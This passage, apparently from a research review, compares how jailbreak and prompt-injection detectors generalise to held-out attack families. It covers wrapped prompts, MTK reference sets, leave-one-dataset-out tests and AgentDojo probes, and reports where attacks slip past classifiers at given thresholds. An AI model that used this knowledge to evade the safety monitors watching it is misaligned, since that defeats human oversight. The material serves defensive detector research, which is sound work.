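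Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alert*, proposed a detector for this setting, which they call zero-shot jailbreak detection. Its training data contains benign and plain harmful prompts but no jailbreak templates. On three benchmarks and three language models, it beat the next-best method by at least 10% in average accuracy and F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct.

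The detector reads two vectors inside the fourth layer that the model multiplies together to produce part of the layer's output. Lin and colleagues chose them by comparing the average value of each number across types of prompt. For number i and prompt type p, they calculated

RD(i, p) = |average for p − average for plain harmful prompts| / standard deviation for plain harmful prompts.

A good number for zero-shot detection has a large RD for benign prompts and a small one for jailbreaks, so it separates benign prompts from harmful ones and keeps wrapped harmful prompts on the harmful side. This criterion leaves out wrapped benign prompts. If their RD were also small, the detector would place them on the harmful side too, and the test would not reveal the problem because its benign prompts are all plain.

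Lin and colleagues also used jailbreaks to choose the layer and vectors. They compared the layers on prompts from AutoDAN, one of the attacks they use to illustrate their task. The classifiers never trained on those prompts, but AutoDAN is not a completely held-out attack family, because the choice of layer depended partly on it.

### Harmful and benign requests in the same wrappers

Luo and colleagues come closest to the evaluation half of the test. They made a plain and a wrapped version of each of the 100 harmful and 100 benign requests in JailbreakBench, with five families of wrapper balanced between the two classes. They had trained their attention-based classifier only on plain prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and harmful text. On Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC for harm was 0.936 on the plain requests and 0.803 on the wrapped ones. Since the wrapped set included both classes,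 the classifier couldn't have achieved 0.803 by detecting the wrapper.

They also report an average effect of harm on the score of 0.521 and an interaction between harm and wrapping of −0.257. The average gap between harmful and benign requests was therefore about 0.65 without wrappers (0.521 + 0.257/2) and about 0.39 with them (0.521 − 0.257/2). Wrapping lowered the average score of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised that of benign requests by about 0.03.

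On average, these wrappers hid harm and did little to make harmless requests look harmful. This is the opposite of the false-alarm problem in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, where a detector trained on plain prompts flagged most wrapped benign prompts. Crossed training would help very little here if it only taught the classifier to ignore a shift common to both classes, because that shift was small. Wrapped training prompts would help only if they led the classifier to a harm signal that plain prompts don't reveal.

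The remaining separation was too weak for a strict threshold. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of benign prompts, the classifier flagged 5.7% of them and about 35 of the 100 wrapped harmful requests. Results on WildJailbreak were similar. The AUROC was 0.850, but the classifier caught only 3% of harmful prompts with a threshold set on benign prompts from the original collection. Setting the threshold on WildJailbreak itself would have raised this to only 25%.

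Luo and colleagues didn't use a one-sided or crossed training set, so their results can't be used to tell whether either would have improved performance. A study that adds these sets could use the results as a baseline. To beat it, a probe trained on four of the five wrapper families would need an AUROC above 0.803 on the fifth, without flagging more of the wrapped benign requests.

### Adding one attack to the reference data

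Tehabsim and colleagues carried out an experiment that resembles one-sided training, although not with a probe. They studied MTK, the detector from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, which compares each new prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer, MTK finds the k benign references whose hidden states are nearest to the prompt's, and calculates

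r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + m_k)/k,

where m_j is the number of malicious references nearer than the j-th nearest benign one. If k is 3 and the counts are 0, 1 and 2, r is 2 + 1 = 3. A second algorithm then flags prompts whose values of r across the layers form an unusual pattern.

They replaced 200 of the malicious references with SAA-style prompts that did not overlap with the test prompts. In a control condition, they replaced the same references with ordinary malicious prompts. They reset the threshold to a 5% false positive rate each time.

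| Model | SAA caught, control | SAA caught, SAA references | Other attacks caught, control | Other attacks caught, SAA references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

Adding examples of SAA made MTK much better at detecting it on three of the four models. Detection of the other eleven attacks did not improve meaningfully on any model, and it collapsed on Mistral. On two of the models, a developer who tested only new SAA prompts would see a large improvement and miss the worse detection of other attacks.

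Like Kwon's result with extra harmful data, this result shows a risk of adding examples to only one class, but it may not apply to crossed training. Tehabsim and colleagues added no SAA-style benign references and tested no wrapped benign prompts, so MTK may have learned to recognise SAA's format. MTK also detects unusual patterns, whereas a probe learns weights from labels, so the two could respond differently to the same data.

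The same study also shows why a detection rate at one threshold can mislead. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%, because their scores were bunched just below the first threshold. Researchers who run the held-out family test should therefore report detection over a range of false positive rates. At a single threshold, a tiny difference between two probes could make one appear to fail and the other to succeed.

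### Leaving out datasets

Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out evaluation withholds one dataset at a time, so training and test prompts come from different sources. But withholding a dataset doesn't always withhold an attack family. With HarmBench withheld, the probe still trains on AdvBench, which also consists of plain harmful requests. A withheld dataset may also differ from the rest in topic, length and source as well as attack style, and any of these differences could cause a drop in performance.

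Fomin had 17 datasets after merging two similar ones. Six were entirely malicious, five were entirely benign and six contained both, so detection and false positive rates mostly come from different datasets. This did not create the gap between ordinary and leave-one-dataset-out tests. Accuracy was also 12.5 points lower in the leave-one-dataset-out test on five of the mixed datasets, excluding the sixth because it was 95% malicious.

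Fomin tried several standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight, balancing the classes and removing the directions that identify the source dataset, but none closed the gap. This isn't surprising if the data lacks a combination of style and label, such as benign prompts in jailbreak templates, because weighting only changes how much existing examples count. Fomin did not try adding such prompts.

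The token that a probe reads can also change the results as much as a new training set might. Fomin's probe classified 43% of HarmBench correctly when it read the last token of the user's message, and 65% when it read the last token before the reply. On another dataset, LLMail, the probe did better at the end of the message, with 71% correct compared with 29% just before the reply. Researchers have to choose the position using only the training families, because choosing it after seeing the results could make almost any training set look good.

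The same caution applies to pooling and the type of classifier. When Luo and colleagues replaced their decision trees with logistic regression, the AUROC stayed at about 0.98 on prompts from the original collection, but averaged over their altered test sets it was 0.55, compared with 0.75 for the trees. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the best probes, which included a version of maximum pooling and one that takes the highest of several rolling averages, outperformed simpler linear probes at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. But every method in the comparison, including classifiers built on language models, still left an attack success rate above 1%. A study that compares training sets should repeat the comparison with more than one kind of probe.

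David and Fomin also left out one dataset at a time, but they did not match their shared pool of benign prompts to each attack's wrappers, so a probe could do well by recognising the attack format.

They also report some evidence that different sources can share a harm signal. On Llama and Qwen models, a probe trained on all but one source had an AUROC of 0.93 or 0.96 on the source left out. On Gemma it was only 0.74, but adding an instruction to classify the message raised it to 0.93. The instruction seems to have brought the directions for different sources closer together, without any change to the probe's training prompts. Researchers could add it to all three versions in the held-out family test to see whether it reduces the need for wrapped benign data.

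One of their results is a reason to publish every held-out score. Merely telling Llama to read the message carefully changed the average AUROC by less than half a point, but AUROC improved on two datasets and fell from 0.83 to 0.63 on a third. A training set could likewise improve detection of personas and ruin detection of encodings without much effect on the average.

### Probes that predict success

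In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) left individual attack methods out of training, which is closer to leaving out attack families than leaving out datasets is. They applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts in total, although 35 × 300 is 10,500. They trained probes on the last token's hidden state, averaged over the layers, to predict whether each attempt would succeed. An automatic grader supplied the labels.

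When the training and test data contained the same attacks, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of the five language models and at least 70% on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then withheld each of the ten most successful attacks from training, one at a time. Accuracy on the withheld attack often fell below the 50% expected from guessing, and the average was typically under 70%. Probes on a Mistral model, which had little safety training, did better.

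These results are discouraging for predicting whether an attack will succeed, but they are weak evidence about probes for harm. Every request in the data was harmful, and the label "negative" meant only that the attack had failed. A perfect harm detector would therefore flag every prompt and be right half the time on a balanced test. The poor transfer suggests that different attacks get past a model's safety training in different ways, but the model could still represent harm the same way in all of them.

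A probe with accuracy well below 50% must rank some failed attacks above successful ones. A misplaced threshold alone would make it flag everything or nothing, which gives 50% on balanced data. Small samples may explain part of the low accuracy. On Llama-3.2-3B, no attack succeeded on more than 14% of requests, so a balanced test of one attack has at most 84 prompts, and chance alone would typically move the accuracy by about 5 points.

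Luo and colleagues got better transfer on the same task. They trained a classifier on harmful requests in template-based wrappers to predict success from attention weights. Its AUROC was 0.875 on a wrapper family left out of training and 0.725 on WildJailbreak. All their wrappers were of the same broad type, while Kirch and colleagues' attacks ranged from prefixes to altered spelling and prompts with many examples. The results may therefore differ because Luo and colleagues' left-out attacks were more like the ones used in training. The two studies also use different measures, and a classifier's ranking of prompts can transfer to new attacks even when its decision threshold doesn't.

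A developer might also want to predict success because a harm classifier can miss successful attacks more often than failed ones. When Luo and colleagues limited their classifier to flagging 5% of benign prompts, it flagged 42.5% of the wrapped attacks that failed on Llama but only 14.8% of those that worked. Only 27 attacks worked, so the second figure is imprecise, but the classifier also ranked successful attacks below failed ones on most of their other tests. This may be because wrappers that weaken the model's representation of harm get past both the model's refusal and the classifier.

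The test on held-out attack families should record which wrapped harmful prompts get a harmful answer and report detection of those separately, because a training set may raise average detection by catching more attacks that the model would have refused anyway. The training labels should still mark whether the request is harmful. If they marked whether the attack succeeded, failed attacks with harmful requests would count as negatives, and training would penalize the probe for detecting the harm in them.

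### Matched training data in new applications

The only direct comparison of matched and unmatched training data in which the test setting differs from the training setting comes from a study of prompt injection. Kale and Vishwanath trained their probes on two of AgentDojo's four simulated applications and tested them on the other two, repeating this for all six possible training pairs. The training data contained no tools, documents or tasks from the test applications. Both rows of the table use the same type of classifier, and the values are medians over six models at the default threshold.

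| Training data | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81% | 58% | 89% |
| With matched negatives | 10% | 15% | 58% |

Training on matched data reduced false alarms on look-alikes, which are harmless notices in the attack's format, and this reduction carried over almost completely to the new applications. False alarms also fell on harmless instructions for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. No probe had trained on such instructions, so the benefit of the matched data generalized beyond the notices used in training.

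At the default threshold, the probe with matched negatives missed 42% of plain-text attacks in new applications, compared with 4% in familiar ones. Kale and Vishwanath found that its scores were lower overall in the new applications, but it still tended to rank plain-text attacks above their clean twins (the same moments without the injected text), with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for their standard probe. Many of the misses therefore seem to be due to the threshold.

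They also tried a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, and counted only attacks that had fooled the agent. The classifier caught 69% of those attacks after standard training and 82% after training with matched negatives. At the default threshold, adding matched negatives had appeared to reduce detection. A researcher who compared one-sided and crossed jailbreak probes at a threshold of 0.5 could be misled in the same way.

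Kale and Vishwanath compared the probes on six models, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins. The probe with matched training caught clearly more attacks than the standard probe on two models, about as many on one and slightly fewer on two. Both probes were weak on the sixth. Training on three applications instead of two made little difference.

This test changed the application but kept an attack format that the probe had seen in training. Kale and Vishwanath built all their test cases from one of AgentDojo's six attack templates, and the training data included attacks in all six. A researcher could use the same six templates for a first test of a new format by removing one from the training data entirely, adding harmless versions of the other five, and measuring false alarms and missed attacks on the sixth.
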